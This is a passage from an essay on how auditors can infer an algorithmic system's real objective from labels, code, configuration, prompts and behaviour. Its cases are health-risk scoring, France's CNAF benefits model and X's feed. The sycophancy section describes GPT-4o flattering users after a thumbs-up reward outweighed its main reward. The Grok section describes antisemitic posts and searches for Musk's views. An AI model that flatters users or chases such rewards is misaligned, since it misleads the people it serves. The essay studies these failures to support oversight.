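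Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a corrected version whose predictions were much fairer and more accurate, according to the same paper. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* recounts that Congress asked a federal health agency in 2020 to review algorithms based on race and ethnicity. But looking for race among a program's inputs would not uncover this kind of fault. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* offers a more direct remedy by telling reviewers to ask whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs.

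Checking a label doesn't have to take much data. The study of bad labels compared total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions as possible labels, using records from 1,024 patients, about 3 per cent of those available.

### Overpayment, error or fraud

The French family-benefits fund, CNAF, runs a system much like the fictional benefits program. It pays 13.8 million households a month and scores them all to help inspectors choose whom to check. La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, obtained source code for the system after a long dispute over access to public records. The group's *Fight against algorithmic social control* describes the system as a fraud risk-scoring algorithm. After the group published its analysis in November 2023, a written question in the Assemblée nationale described a score of 1 as the highest risk of fraud.

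CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) defines the training target as a household overpaid by at least €600 in total, over at least six months. The 2018 model had the same target. This target is overpayment rather than fraud, because the label does not record intent, which is what distinguishes fraud from error.

CNAF says that these checks look for mistakes in people's declarations, even if they sometimes uncover fraud. In 2024 the model led to 166,000 checks. Only 7 per cent of them ended in a finding of fraud, but these made up 26 per cent of all the fraud that the fund detected. In a reply in the Assemblée nationale, the government described the aim as fighting errors, whether or not they amount to fraud. The trade union CGT Finances agrees that the algorithm finds overpayments but accuses the fund of deliberately passing them off as fraud afterwards.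 Nobody could confirm or refute that accusation from the label, because doing so would require the files of people whom CNAF classified as fraudsters and the evidence of intent in each.

Like the fictional office, CNAF leaves underpayments out of its label. CNAF's *Séance du comité d’éthique sur les usages des données* (2025) records that when members of its ethics committee asked why in October 2025, the fund replied that 90 per cent of underpayments get corrected over time, against 40 per cent of overpayments. That is a reasonable justification for a fund with few inspectors, but a fund that mainly wanted to recover its money could give the same one.

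CNAF chose its training cases more carefully than the fictional office did. It used 12,000 files drawn at random from 2022 and 2023 surveys, so the model did not learn from inspectors' earlier suspicions. The age of the training data was a bigger problem. CNAF built its previous model on records from October 2015 to March 2017 and used it until January 2026, through major reforms of two benefits.

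The €600 minimum strongly affects who gets checked. The target requires an overpayment of roughly €100 a month, which a household receiving less than €200 a month can't easily reach. In the sample, 10 per cent of such households met the target, against 33 per cent of those receiving more than €1,400. If CNAF had defined a serious overpayment as a percentage of what a household was owed, its list of households to check would probably look quite different.

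The published model shows how this feeds into a score. Each characteristic has an odds ratio, which multiplies the odds of being in the target (the probability divided by one minus the probability). For the months before France introduced pre-filled income forms, total benefits of €200 to €1,400 a month multiply the odds by 1.5, compared with less than €200. Receiving more than €250 a month of *prime d'activité*, a top-up for low earners, multiplies them by 2.7, compared with receiving none. A household that would otherwise have a 5 per cent risk therefore moves to about 18 per cent:

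0.05 / 0.95 × 1.5 × 2.7 ≈ 0.21, and 0.21 / 1.21 ≈ 0.18

A second model covers the months since the forms changed. It multiplies the odds by 2.9 for people who corrected their pre-filled income downwards at least twice, by more than €150 a month on average, if the specialist unit did not verify the corrections. CNAF says such people may simply have misunderstood what to declare.

No fixed score triggers a check. Inspectors work from a list ranked from highest score to lowest, and CNAF stresses that they can depart from it. But La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), a court brief, quotes committee minutes according to which inspectors check nearly all the files in the top 1 per cent. In practice, the threshold depends on how many checks the fund can carry out. CNAF expects pre-filled forms to free inspectors for more of these checks, so the threshold could fall without anyone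 editing the code.

The brief also quotes CNAF's admission that its targeting tends "by construction" to affect low-income households more than richer ones. Many of the benefits are means-tested, so a search for large overpayments would lead to poorer households whatever the fund's motive. La Quadrature du Net therefore goes too far in taking the admission as confirmation that the aim is to target people on low incomes. According to CNAF, the model also selects fewer households with no income than a random draw would, which would be strange if the fund were targeting the poorest. Still, CNAF considered other targets for the new model and kept the old target, knowing by then whom it affected.

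Fifteen organisations took the case to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, in October 2024. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) reports that the coalition had grown to 25 by January 2026, and that the national ombudsman had supported the discrimination claim. CNAF argues that it needs the disputed information to calculate benefits. The plaintiffs reply that using information for that purpose is different from using it to decide whom to check. They expected a hearing in spring 2026, but no ruling appears to have been issued by early December.

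CNAF published the new model's code on 15 January 2026. But the plaintiffs' challenge began under the 2018 model, and in February they were still waiting to see that model's variables. The code they had analysed in 2023 must therefore have been from an even older version. An auditor who wants to know what the fund was predicting in a given year has to check which model it was using then.

### A reward for being liked

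In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and it became noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened. OpenAI first trains a model on examples of good answers, then has it respond to prompts and scores the responses on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and adherence to the Model Spec. For this update, the company added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

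OpenAI does not give its formula, but a simple invented one shows how a reasonable new term can do this:

total reward = (1 − *w*) × main reward + *w* × thumbs reward

Suppose the total reward gives thumbs ratings a weight of *w* and the main reward a weight of 1 − *w*. A candid answer earns 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on thumbs, while a flattering one earns 0.6 and 0.9. If *w* is 0.1, the candid answer scores 0.77 and the flattering one 0.63. If *w* is 0.4, the candid answer scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72. The flattering answer scores higher once *w* passes one third, even though nobody has written a rule in favour of flattery and each reward looks sensible alone. An auditor who had the list of reward signals but not their weights could not tell which answer training would favour.

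OpenAI had chances to notice the model's sycophancy before launch. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good, and users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI decided to launch despite the testers' concerns. It completed the release on Friday 25 April, changed the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

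The sycophancy in OpenAI's GPT-4o update looks much more like the result of a bad measurement than of a hidden aim. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and said in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. But the quick withdrawal is weaker evidence of the company's priorities than it seems. OpenAI launched the update because test users liked it and, by its own account, withdrew it after watching early use and feedback. A company that cared only about pleasing users might have done the same. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. Stronger evidence would be a version that users preferred but OpenAI refused to release because it was sycophantic.

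### A poor measure or another aim

OpenAI admitted that its reward was wrong, but it is harder to tell whether the health-risk software was meant to predict cost or used cost as a poor measure of need.

There is a decent case that predicting cost was the tool's real purpose. Developers choose a label deliberately, early on, and everything the model learns depends on it. An organisation that pays for care has good reason to want to know which patients will be expensive, whether or not they are the sickest. "Finding patients who need help" might then be an attractive description of a tool for forecasting bills. Such a buyer would be more satisfied the better the software predicted cost, so the mismatch between cost and illness could last for years without anyone complaining.

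There are also practical reasons to use cost as a proxy for need. Hospital databases don't record need directly, but they have costs for nearly every patient, in the same units, and sicker people do usually cost more. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that the failure came from gaps in knowledge. The data scientists may not have realised how far unequal access would distort costs, and compliance staff may not have known how to test for it. Almost every trained system relies on a proxy that fails somewhere, so a failure alone doesn't prove that a system has a hidden purpose.

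Statistical tests can show that a label measures something other than the system's stated purpose. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) proposes one, based on the idea from psychology that a measure of one thing should not measure something else instead. Such a test might well show that the health-risk software tracked spending better than sickness. Both sides could accept that result, because they disagree about why the developers used spending.

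To judge whether the developers meant to predict illness or spending, an auditor would want to know what other labels they could have used. Choosing cost is easy to excuse if they had only billing records, and harder if they also had diagnoses and test results. Design papers and early evaluations could also show whether the developers checked that the patients they selected were ill. They probably would have checked at some point if they cared about illness and used cost for convenience, but they would have had no need to if they wanted to forecast spending.

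As with Facebook's points, the best evidence is what happened after somebody pointed out the gap. Health systems that wanted to find sick patients should have been glad to switch to a label closer to illness if it was cheap and worked about as well. Those that wanted to predict spending would have kept the old label or bought the new one as a separate product.

CNAF analysed alternative targets before keeping the old one, and that analysis would be worth reading. The fund tested the new model on how many large overpayments it found and how much money they involved, which fits an aim of recovering money slightly better than an aim of paying everyone correctly. It has also promised to track the underpayments that checks uncover. If one of the rejected targets counted errors in both directions, and would have found nearly as much overpaid money and many more underpaid people, CNAF would need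 a better reason for rejecting it than the one it gave the ethics committee.

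## What code, configuration and prompts can prove

CNAF published its new model with the odds ratios, so anyone can work out a household's score and see what raised it. X has published several versions of the software behind its "For you" feed since 2023. The September 2025 version contains the formula for ranking posts but not the numbers that go into it. Bekavac and Mayer's audit of that version is a good test of how much an outsider can learn from code alone.

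### Reading a feed backwards

The repository has about 615,000 lines, spread over dozens of services, and nobody could usefully read it from beginning to end. Bekavac and Mayer started from the timeline that users see and worked back in five steps:

1. List the parts worth inspecting, using X's help pages and posts by the company and its staff. They used these statements only to decide where to look, never as evidence of what the code does.
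2. Find the code that assembles the timeline and follow its connections to each part on the list.
3. Check reachability, which means checking that the feed's software actually calls the part. Set aside anything that it never calls.
4. Trace every signal the part uses back to its source, until the source turns up in the repository or the trail leaves it.
5. Grade the part by how much an outsider can see of it, and record each place where the trail left the repository as a dead end.

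X had made the 2025 update as a single change to the repository, adding 65,319 lines and removing 3,195, so comparing it with the previous version showed what was new.

The grades run from fully visible to almost invisible. Several of the examples involve Grok, the language model made by Elon Musk's company xAI.

| Class | What the release contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | The rule and its numbers | Dropping posts more than 48 hours old |
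| II | The rule, but not the numbers X runs it with | Lowering posts from accounts the viewer does not follow |
| III | Only the request to an outside service or model | Grok's judgment that a post is spam |
| IV | Only a name | The internal table of "evergreen" posts |

### One reply on its way to the screen

Suppose a paying subscriber writes a reply that X's software could show to someone who does not follow the author. The software collects candidates like this one from about 35 sources. It drops the reply if it is too old or the viewer has already seen it, and otherwise attaches information such as the author's subscription status. A model called Navi, which X did not release, then predicts how likely the viewer is to react in each of 15 ways. The reply's initial score is the weighted sum of these predictions.

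Two further factors then lower the total. One applies because the viewer does not follow the author and the other because the post is a reply. The code gives both a default value of 0.75:

0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625

A reply that scored 8 would therefore drop to 4.5 and rank below a friend's post that scored 5. But X can override the defaults while the system is running. If it had set both factors to 0.9, the reply would have scored 6.48 and stayed ahead. The code proves that X built a way to lower the scores of such replies, and the defaults suggest by how much, but only the configuration can show which post the viewer would have seen first.

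All 30 weights on the predicted reactions default to zero. With those values every post would score zero and the software could not rank them, so X must set the real values somewhere else. An auditor can learn slightly more from the permitted ranges. The weight for reporting a post can range from −20,000 to 0, so within those limits X cannot reward posts for attracting reports. Five weights for time spent on a post cannot be negative. Another 22 can be positive or negative, so an auditor cannot tell from their ranges whether X rewards or penalises those reactions.

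The default settings of on/off switches are just as unreliable as evidence of how a deployed system runs. The code that attaches Grok's annotations to posts is off by default, although X had announced that it was bringing Grok into the feed.

### Dead ends and dead code

Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead ends in code that the feed reaches. The missing parts include both ranking models, the production values of the weights, the definitions of Grok's labels and the process that fills the evergreen table. Without them, an outsider cannot tell which reactions X rewards, how much a subscription counts or what makes Grok label a post "low quality".

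A dead end isn't good evidence that a company is hiding a bad motive. Companies have ordinary reasons to keep ranking weights from competitors, and spammers could use published thresholds to stay just inside them. Bekavac and Mayer point out that outsiders can't judge from the release whether those reasons justify a particular omission. They treat the list of omissions as a set of requests to make under the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets approved researchers ask large platforms for data.

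They also found 36 references to settings that the release does not define. These were in parts of the 2023 software that X had left in the repository but that the 2025 feed never calls. The unused code included filters against posts from "competitor" accounts and links to competitors' sites. An auditor who searched the code for "competitor" could have accused X of suppressing its rivals in 2025, based on code that no longer ran.

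The old code is still evidence about 2023, when X's repository defined those settings, but the auditor would need that year's configuration to know whether X had switched the filters on. The reachability check follows only the connections in the published code, and X may connect the parts differently on its own servers.

### What a paid badge buys

The blue checkmark once meant that Twitter had confirmed the identity of a notable account, but X now sells it with a subscription. The March 2023 code multiplied the score of a subscriber's post by 4 for followers and by 2 for everyone else. In a follower's feed, a subscriber's post with a score of 3 would have ranked above other posts scoring below 12. The code also exempted subscribers' posts from the usual rule that a post could reach a stranger only if someone in the stranger's network had liked it or followed its author.

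Rules like these are about as clear as code gets, because they apply only to accounts with the badge and somebody had to choose the number 4. They don't show why X wanted subscribers to reach more people. Musk said that month that favouring verified accounts was the only realistic way to deal with swarms of AI bots, but a company that only wanted to sell subscriptions would have written the same rule. In July 2023 X added smaller boosts, of 1.1 and 1.3, for creators eligible to sell subscriptions to their own posts. Revenue explains that change better than protection against bots does, though X may also have wanted to keep popular writers.

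By 2025 these boosts were gone or sat in code that the feed did not run. But Navi still received the author's subscription status as an input and could use it to raise or lower a score, even if nobody intended that. If the old boosts had earned subscribers more reactions, a model trained on records from that period could have learned to predict more reactions to their posts. The old policy would then have continued without any code that specified it. To find out, an auditor would need to run the model on each post twice, changing only the author's subscription status.

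X's subscription also affects push notifications. Bekavac and Mayer found that these still come from an older recommendation service, which puts subscribers' posts first by default. An auditor who checked only the feed would have missed this.

The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for three breaches, including the checkmark's deceptive design. The decision addressed what the checkmark leads users to believe about an account, not ranking. A regulator could use the code to prove that the checkmark also increased an account's reach under the 2023 design, but would need the model or X's internal tests to prove it for 2025.

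### A label "only for metrics"

When X has the Grok layer switched on, Grok attaches 13 annotations to each post, one of which classifies the post's politics with values such as left, right and neutral. A comment in the code describes this label as "used only for metrics tracking" and as having no effect on recommendations. The computer ignores comments when it runs the code, so a comment can be false without breaking anything.

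Bekavac and Mayer therefore checked the comment. No filter, factor or model input in the release uses the label, which supports the comment. They also found code that counts how many left, right and neutral posts each viewer receives and logs the totals with the viewer's user ID. This logging is off by default. The release does not show who reads the logs, or whether X uses them for advertising or to train other models.

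The label could also affect the feed through people. If managers compared the political counts for two versions of the feed and kept the one they preferred, the label would influence what users saw, although no code connected it to the ranking. An auditor could find that out only from launch records. (The label cannot explain the rightward shift in the 2023 experiment on X's users, because X added the Grok layer later.)

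Names in code need the same treatment as comments. The main ranking software drops "evergreen" posts after 48 hours like any others, although the name suggests they are exempt from the age limit. The term refers to extra routes for finding posts, all of them off by default. Engineers can also choose misleading names on purpose, as Volkswagen's did when they gave emissions-cheating software a name related to engine noise.

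### The releases of 2026

In January 2026 X published a rewritten version of the system in a new repository. Musk had promised to release all the code that decides which posts users see and to update it every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reports that X withheld the ranking weights "for security reasons" and left out the training data and the trained model. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, said the release gave a pretence of transparency because nobody could use it for oversight.

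A larger version followed in May. It came with a small trained model, and Bessi, who writes a newsletter on machine learning, said people could run the system on their own machines. The developer Björn Roberg found that more than sixty named settings had no values and that one file was invalid code because somebody had deleted half a condition (*xAI open-sourced their ranker. It doesn't compile*). Both accounts are probably right, because the demonstration and the software for X's own servers are separate parts of the repository.

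Roberg argues convincingly that setting names are informative even without their values, because they show what a company considers worth adjusting. One setting is a factor for showing new users posts from accounts they don't follow. It suggests that somebody at X considered treating new users differently, but X could have set the factor to the same value it uses for everyone else.

X published the missing weights on 13 August. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists them, including these:

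| Predicted reaction | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Copy the link to share it | 20 |
| Choose "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Report the post | −234 |

Some readers concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, since 234 divided by 0.5 is 468. X added an explanation the next day. The weights apply to predicted probabilities rather than to actual likes and reports, and a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. Suppose the model gives a viewer a 2 per cent chance of liking a post and a 0.001 per cent chance of reporting it:

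like: 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01

report: 0.00001 × (−234) = −0.00234

The like then counts about four times as much as the report. A weight therefore doesn't show how much a reaction affects the feed unless the auditor also knows how often the model predicts it. The large weight on copied links may mean that X particularly wants people to share posts elsewhere, or only that people rarely copy links.

All the reactions Antipov lists are things a viewer might do with a post, which fits the view that the feed optimizes for engagement. The configuration also used 0.75 for posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow, the same value as the default in the 2025 code, so the default was a good guess for that factor, at least for the rewritten system.

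These values go out of date quickly. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a reading of the releases by an X user, Mick, lists five successive weights for "not interested", from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in December. The December code also refers to labels for posts that fish for replies. According to X's description, such posts earn no points for predicted replies, but Mick could not find the last switch that would confirm this. If he read the code correctly, even the much fuller releases are not enough to confirm some important behavior.

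Outsiders also have no way to confirm that X runs the code it publishes. Messing, in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, saw nothing in the 2023 release to suggest it was inauthentic, which is reassuring but far from proof. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Musk promised to invite outside reviewers to compare the running system with the public code. Without such a review, auditors can use the published code to predict which posts real users should see, then check whether those users see them.

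Even code that is known to run may do something nobody intended. MediaPost's *X* (2026) reports that in July X fixed an error that may have been filling feeds with posts from accounts users did not follow. Before the fix, auditors of the live code could have found the mechanism and measured its effect, but they would have been wrong to conclude that the feed was meant to work that way.

### Configuration in ordinary language

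A system prompt shapes a chatbot's behavior somewhat as weights and switches shape a feed's, but it is written in language anyone can read. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) discusses a US executive order on "woke AI" in the federal government and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, both of which treat system prompts as something authorities can ask about.

Governing AI through prompts arguably depends on two assumptions: that a prompt reveals what somebody intends the system to do, and that writing a constraint into the prompt makes the system follow it. An auditor needs only the first assumption to treat a prompt as evidence of intended function, but needs both to treat it as evidence of the effective objective, and the second is much shakier.

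Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 papers on what system prompts can achieve. Some report that stating values explicitly reduces unsafe answers, or that operators can change a model's behaviour immediately by editing the prompt. Others find that models follow values built in by their developers, such as helpfulness, more reliably than values added in a prompt. They also find that some models remain unsafe for particular uses despite explicit safety instructions. Small changes in wording, such as replacing "must" with "should", can also affect the response.

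A prompt also rarely contains all of a system's instructions. The company that trained the model sets rules that its customers cannot override, the customer adds its own, and users may add lasting preferences that rank below both. These parties often can't see each other's text. If the benefits office used a chatbot that refused to discuss appeals with claimants, the refusal might come from the model company's rules, and the office's prompt might not mention appeals.

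### Grok's prompts in 2025

Grok answers users who tag it in posts on X. In May 2025 it began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts on unrelated subjects, including baseball. xAI said that somebody had changed the prompt without authorisation in the early hours of 14 May to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to review such changes more strictly and began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub.

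On xAI's account, the altered prompt was good evidence of what one person wanted but no evidence of what the company wanted. It was also a poor guide to Grok's behaviour, since its author probably didn't want Grok to raise South Africa with baseball fans. xAI had given a similar explanation in February, when users found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an employee who had made the change without asking. After two such explanations in three months, an auditor would reasonably want records of who made and approved each prompt change.

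Publishing the prompts did not prevent the worst incident. On 8 July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. Readers of the published prompts pointed to a recent instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and xAI deleted it. Four days later the company blamed different instructions to be engaging, to match the tone of the post Grok was answering and not to fear offending people who are politically correct. An update had brought these instructions back for about 16 hours.

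None of those instructions mentions Jews or Hitler. Somebody reading them in advance might have expected rudeness, but hardly antisemitism. xAI said it identified the lines by ablation, removing parts of the prompt and testing what changed. The historian Angus Johnston disputed the explanation, pointing to a widely shared exchange in which Grok introduced the antisemitism itself, with no earlier bigoted post to imitate. That seems a fair objection to blaming the instruction about tone, though the other instructions could still have contributed.

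Ablation, which means removing part of a prompt to see what changes, is the right way to use a prompt as evidence of behaviour. Suppose the benefits office's chatbot has an instruction to keep answers short, and it often leaves out the deadline for appeals. An auditor could put the same hundred questions to it with and without that instruction. If the deadline appeared in 30 answers with the instruction and 80 without it, the instruction would explain most of the omissions. The test wouldn't show whether the office wanted claimants to miss the deadline. The auditor would also need the same version of the model and the full set of instructions, which outsiders seldom have.

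An auditor can also find a behaviour that no instruction explains. Days after the antisemitic posts, users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions about subjects such as Israel and the Palestinians. The programmer Simon Willison found nothing in its system prompt that told it to. He suspected that Grok searched for Musk's views because it could identify xAI as its builder and Musk as xAI's owner. xAI gave much the same explanation and added an instruction to form views independently of what Musk or the company had said.

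Prompts often grow through such repairs, and Neumann and colleagues note that companies use quick edits to fix problems after they appear. An instruction that forbids something is therefore a fair sign that the system has done it before, or that somebody feared it would, but much weaker evidence that the system has stopped.

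## Inferring an objective from behaviour

When no prompt or published code explains a behaviour, as with Grok's searches for Musk's opinions, an auditor can observe the system's choices and look for an objective that would make them good ones. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning, because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and finds the behaviour. It is the most formal way to estimate a system's effective objective, and the mathematics also shows how much an auditor can infer from behaviour alone.

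### States, actions and rewards

Suppose a more advanced version of the benefits program handles each claim from start to finish. A state is the situation it faces, such as a new claim or a held one. An action is something it can do there, such as paying or holding. Its policy is the rule that says which action it takes in each state, and the reward is the number of points each step earns. A discount factor, written γ and set between 0 and 1, makes later points count for less. The total for a series of steps is

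r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher total on average.

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave methods for finding a reward under which an observed policy is optimal. The main difficulty, which they called degeneracy, is that the same policy is optimal under many rewards.

The simplest example is a constant reward. If every action earns one point in every state, all policies earn the same total, so whatever the system does is optimal. An auditor can rule out a constant reward by assuming that a system with several equally good actions will sometimes take each of them. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) points out that a reward of zero fits any policy only without that assumption. Ng and Russell suggested preferring rewards that make the observed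 policy look much better than its alternatives. This gives the auditor a usable answer, but no evidence that it is the right one.

### Two rewards for one policy

Other rewards look informative and still cannot be told apart. Give each state *s* any number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and add this to the reward for moving from *s* to the next state *s′*:

γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

This is called potential shaping, and it never changes which policy is best. An example with three states shows why. A new claim has a potential of 2, a held claim has 20 and a closed claim has 0, and γ is 0.9.

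| Step | Original reward | Added term | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| New claim: pay at once and close | 5 | 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 | 3 |
| New claim: hold the payment | 0 | 0.9 × 20 − 2 = 16 | 16 |
| Held claim: investigate and close | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 20 = −20 | −10 |
| Held claim: close without checking | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 20 = −20 | −20 |

Under the original reward, paying at once earns 5, holding and then investigating earns 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and holding without checking earns 0. Under the new reward, paying at once earns 3, holding and then investigating earns 16 + 0.9 × (−10) = 7, and holding without checking earns 16 + 0.9 × (−20) = −2. Every total falls by 2, so holding and then investigating is still the best policy by the same margin.

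The added terms cancel along each route, except for the potential of the starting state. Entering the held state adds 0.9 × 20 = 18 points, and leaving it one step later subtracts 20, which the discount reduces to 18. Every route from a new claim therefore loses the same amount, the potential of that starting state.

The original reward gives points for checking claims, much as the manual would suggest. The new one gives 16 points for holding people's money and takes points away for investigating. An auditor who recovered only the new one might report a scandal, even though the original fits the program's behaviour equally well.

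*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), by Ng, Russell and Daishi Harada, proved that potential shaping always preserves the best policy. It also showed that, without more knowledge of the environment, the only other changes guaranteed to do so are multiplying the reward by a positive number and adding a constant.

A system that makes occasional mistakes reveals a little more about its objective than a perfect one. If it makes small mistakes often and large ones rarely, the frequencies show how much better one action is than another. But *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that even complete knowledge of such a system's behaviour does not determine the potentials or how an action's average reward is spread over its possible outcomes.

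Auditors can learn more by watching a system in changed circumstances. Suppose the investigators go on strike, so held claims are closed without being examined, and the program can take this into account. If it earns points for checking claims, holding no longer earns anything and it should pay at once. If it earns 16 points for holding a payment, regardless of what happens next, it will keep holding. This test distinguishes between two simple accounts of what earns points. It cannot remove the ambiguity completely, because someone could recalculate the shaping terms for the new route and again have two rewards that fit the behaviour.

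### Bad aims and bad planning

So far the auditor has assumed that the system is good at earning its reward, or at least that its mistakes follow a known pattern. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. The paper is about how a machine might learn what people want, but its argument also applies to auditing an AI system.

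"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) divides an agent into a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases and errors. An auditor sees only the behaviour, and for any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. Suppose a benefits program stops correct payments to people with irregular wages. It might be trying to stop overpayments and doing it badly, or trying to stop payments to people with irregular wages and doing it well. An auditor who could predict its decision on every possible claim still couldn't tell from those decisions which explanation was right.

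The obvious response is to choose the simpler explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails, because some useless explanations are about as simple as an explanation can be:

- The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner ignores it and produces the observed behaviour.
- The reward is one point for doing whatever the agent in fact does, and the planner takes the action with the most points.
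- The reward is minus one point for doing what the agent does, and the planner takes the action with the fewest points.

One measure of an explanation's simplicity is the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Some explanations need little more than a description of the behaviour, but a sensible explanation of a person also needs to say how strong each of their biases is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include details like that.

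If the benefits program seeks overpayments and plans well, then a program that seeks to *avoid* overpayments and gets every decision backwards would behave identically, and describing it would take hardly any more words. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about which aims are likely and what counts as a reasonable attempt to achieve them. People must already share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about each other's motives.

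The argument that useless explanations are simple is solid, but the claim that sensible ones are more complex is less certain, and Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture. Critics reply that a person's real aims and habits produced the behaviour, so the shortest description of the behaviour might well include them. In that case the useless explanations would be slightly longer, because they would have to contain the sensible one. Critics also say that a preference for simplicity ought to favour an explanation without two needless minus signs, even if the saving is tiny.

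Another objection is that the argument proves too much. The same reasoning could "explain" the history of the universe with empty laws of nature and a starting condition that lists every event, yet physicists still manage to find laws. Armstrong answers that physicists are trying to predict what happens, including in experiments nobody has run, whereas an observer who can already predict everything a person would do still has to decide which parts of that behaviour were mistakes. That seems right, and an auditor has to make the same decision about an AI system.

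The problem is often milder for software than for people, because an auditor may know something about the planner. X's published code sorts posts by score and puts the highest first, so an auditor can dismiss the idea that the feed is meant to show the worst posts and keeps failing. But the scores depend on predictions, which can be systematically wrong. Reading the sorting code would not settle the question about irregular wages.

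### Cases where two objectives disagree

An auditor often has only two serious candidate rewards to compare and rarely has to consider every possible one. The informative cases are those where the two conflict, as with the changes the benefits office tested.

Suppose a video site says that its recommender maximises satisfaction, which it measures by asking viewers to rate videos out of five. Critics say that it maximises viewing time. The recommender chooses between two videos at a time, and the auditor has good estimates of both quantities:

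| Video A | Video B | Longer viewing | Higher satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cookery lesson: 12 minutes, rated 4.4 | Phone advertisement: 1 minute, rated 1.9 | A | A |
| Football highlights: 9 minutes, rated 4.1 | Blurred concert clip: 2 minutes, rated 2.5 | A | A |
| Celebrity feud: 25 minutes, rated 2.3 | Mending a puncture: 4 minutes, rated 4.7 | A | B |

People tend to spend longer watching what they like, so suppose the two objectives disagree in only one of every 200 ordinary choices. Suppose too that the recommender makes the choice its objective favours 80 per cent of the time.

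When the cookery lesson competes with the advertisement, the recommender chooses the lesson with probability 0.8 under both theories, so seeing that choice does not change the odds between them. When the feud competes with the puncture, the recommender chooses the feud with probability 0.8 under the theory that it maximises viewing time, and 0.2 under the satisfaction theory. Seeing it choose the feud therefore multiplies the odds in favour of viewing time by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and seeing it choose the puncture divides them by 4.

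If the auditor collects 100 ordinary choices, there is a 61 per cent chance that none of them involves a disagreement (0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61). The auditor could instead construct five pairs like the feud and the puncture. If the recommender picks the longer viewing time in four of them and the higher satisfaction in one, the odds become

4⁴ / 4 = 64 to 1

in favour of viewing time. An auditor who started with no preference between the theories would now be about 98 per cent sure. Meeting five disagreements by chance would take about 1,000 ordinary choices, and the other 995 would contribute nothing to the comparison. They might make the auditor feel more confident, because both theories would keep predicting them well.

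Auditors can run tests like this if they can choose the inputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* lists this as an advantage of black-box access, since auditors can try situations that have not come up yet. It also compares an audit to a legal case, in which one side gets the benefit of the doubt and the other must produce enough evidence to overcome it. A regulator might presume that the site's account is true and require odds of 100 to 1 against it before rejecting it. Five tests would fall short, but a sixth in which the recommender chose the longer viewing time would bring the odds to 256 to 1.

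The calculation compares only the theories the auditor thought of. If longer videos carry more advertisements, a recommender that maximises advertising revenue would also choose the feud. To separate revenue from viewing time, the auditor would need new pairs, perhaps a long video without advertisements against a short one with several. The calculation also treats the mistakes as independent. If the recommender overrates anything with a celebrity in it, five celebrity videos provide roughly as much evidence as one.

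Armstrong and Mindermann's problem also applies here. The recommender might be optimising for satisfaction but predicting it badly, for example by treating long viewing time as a sign of enjoyment. It would then choose the feud for the same reason as a recommender that maximises viewing time. The auditor could reduce this doubt by using viewers who have rated many similar videos. If the recommender has hundreds of ratings showing that someone dislikes celebrity feuds and still recommends one, bad prediction becomes a less plausible explanation. Even then, the test would show only the recommender's objective, which may differ from the one its developers intended.

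### Purposes that a plan can rule out

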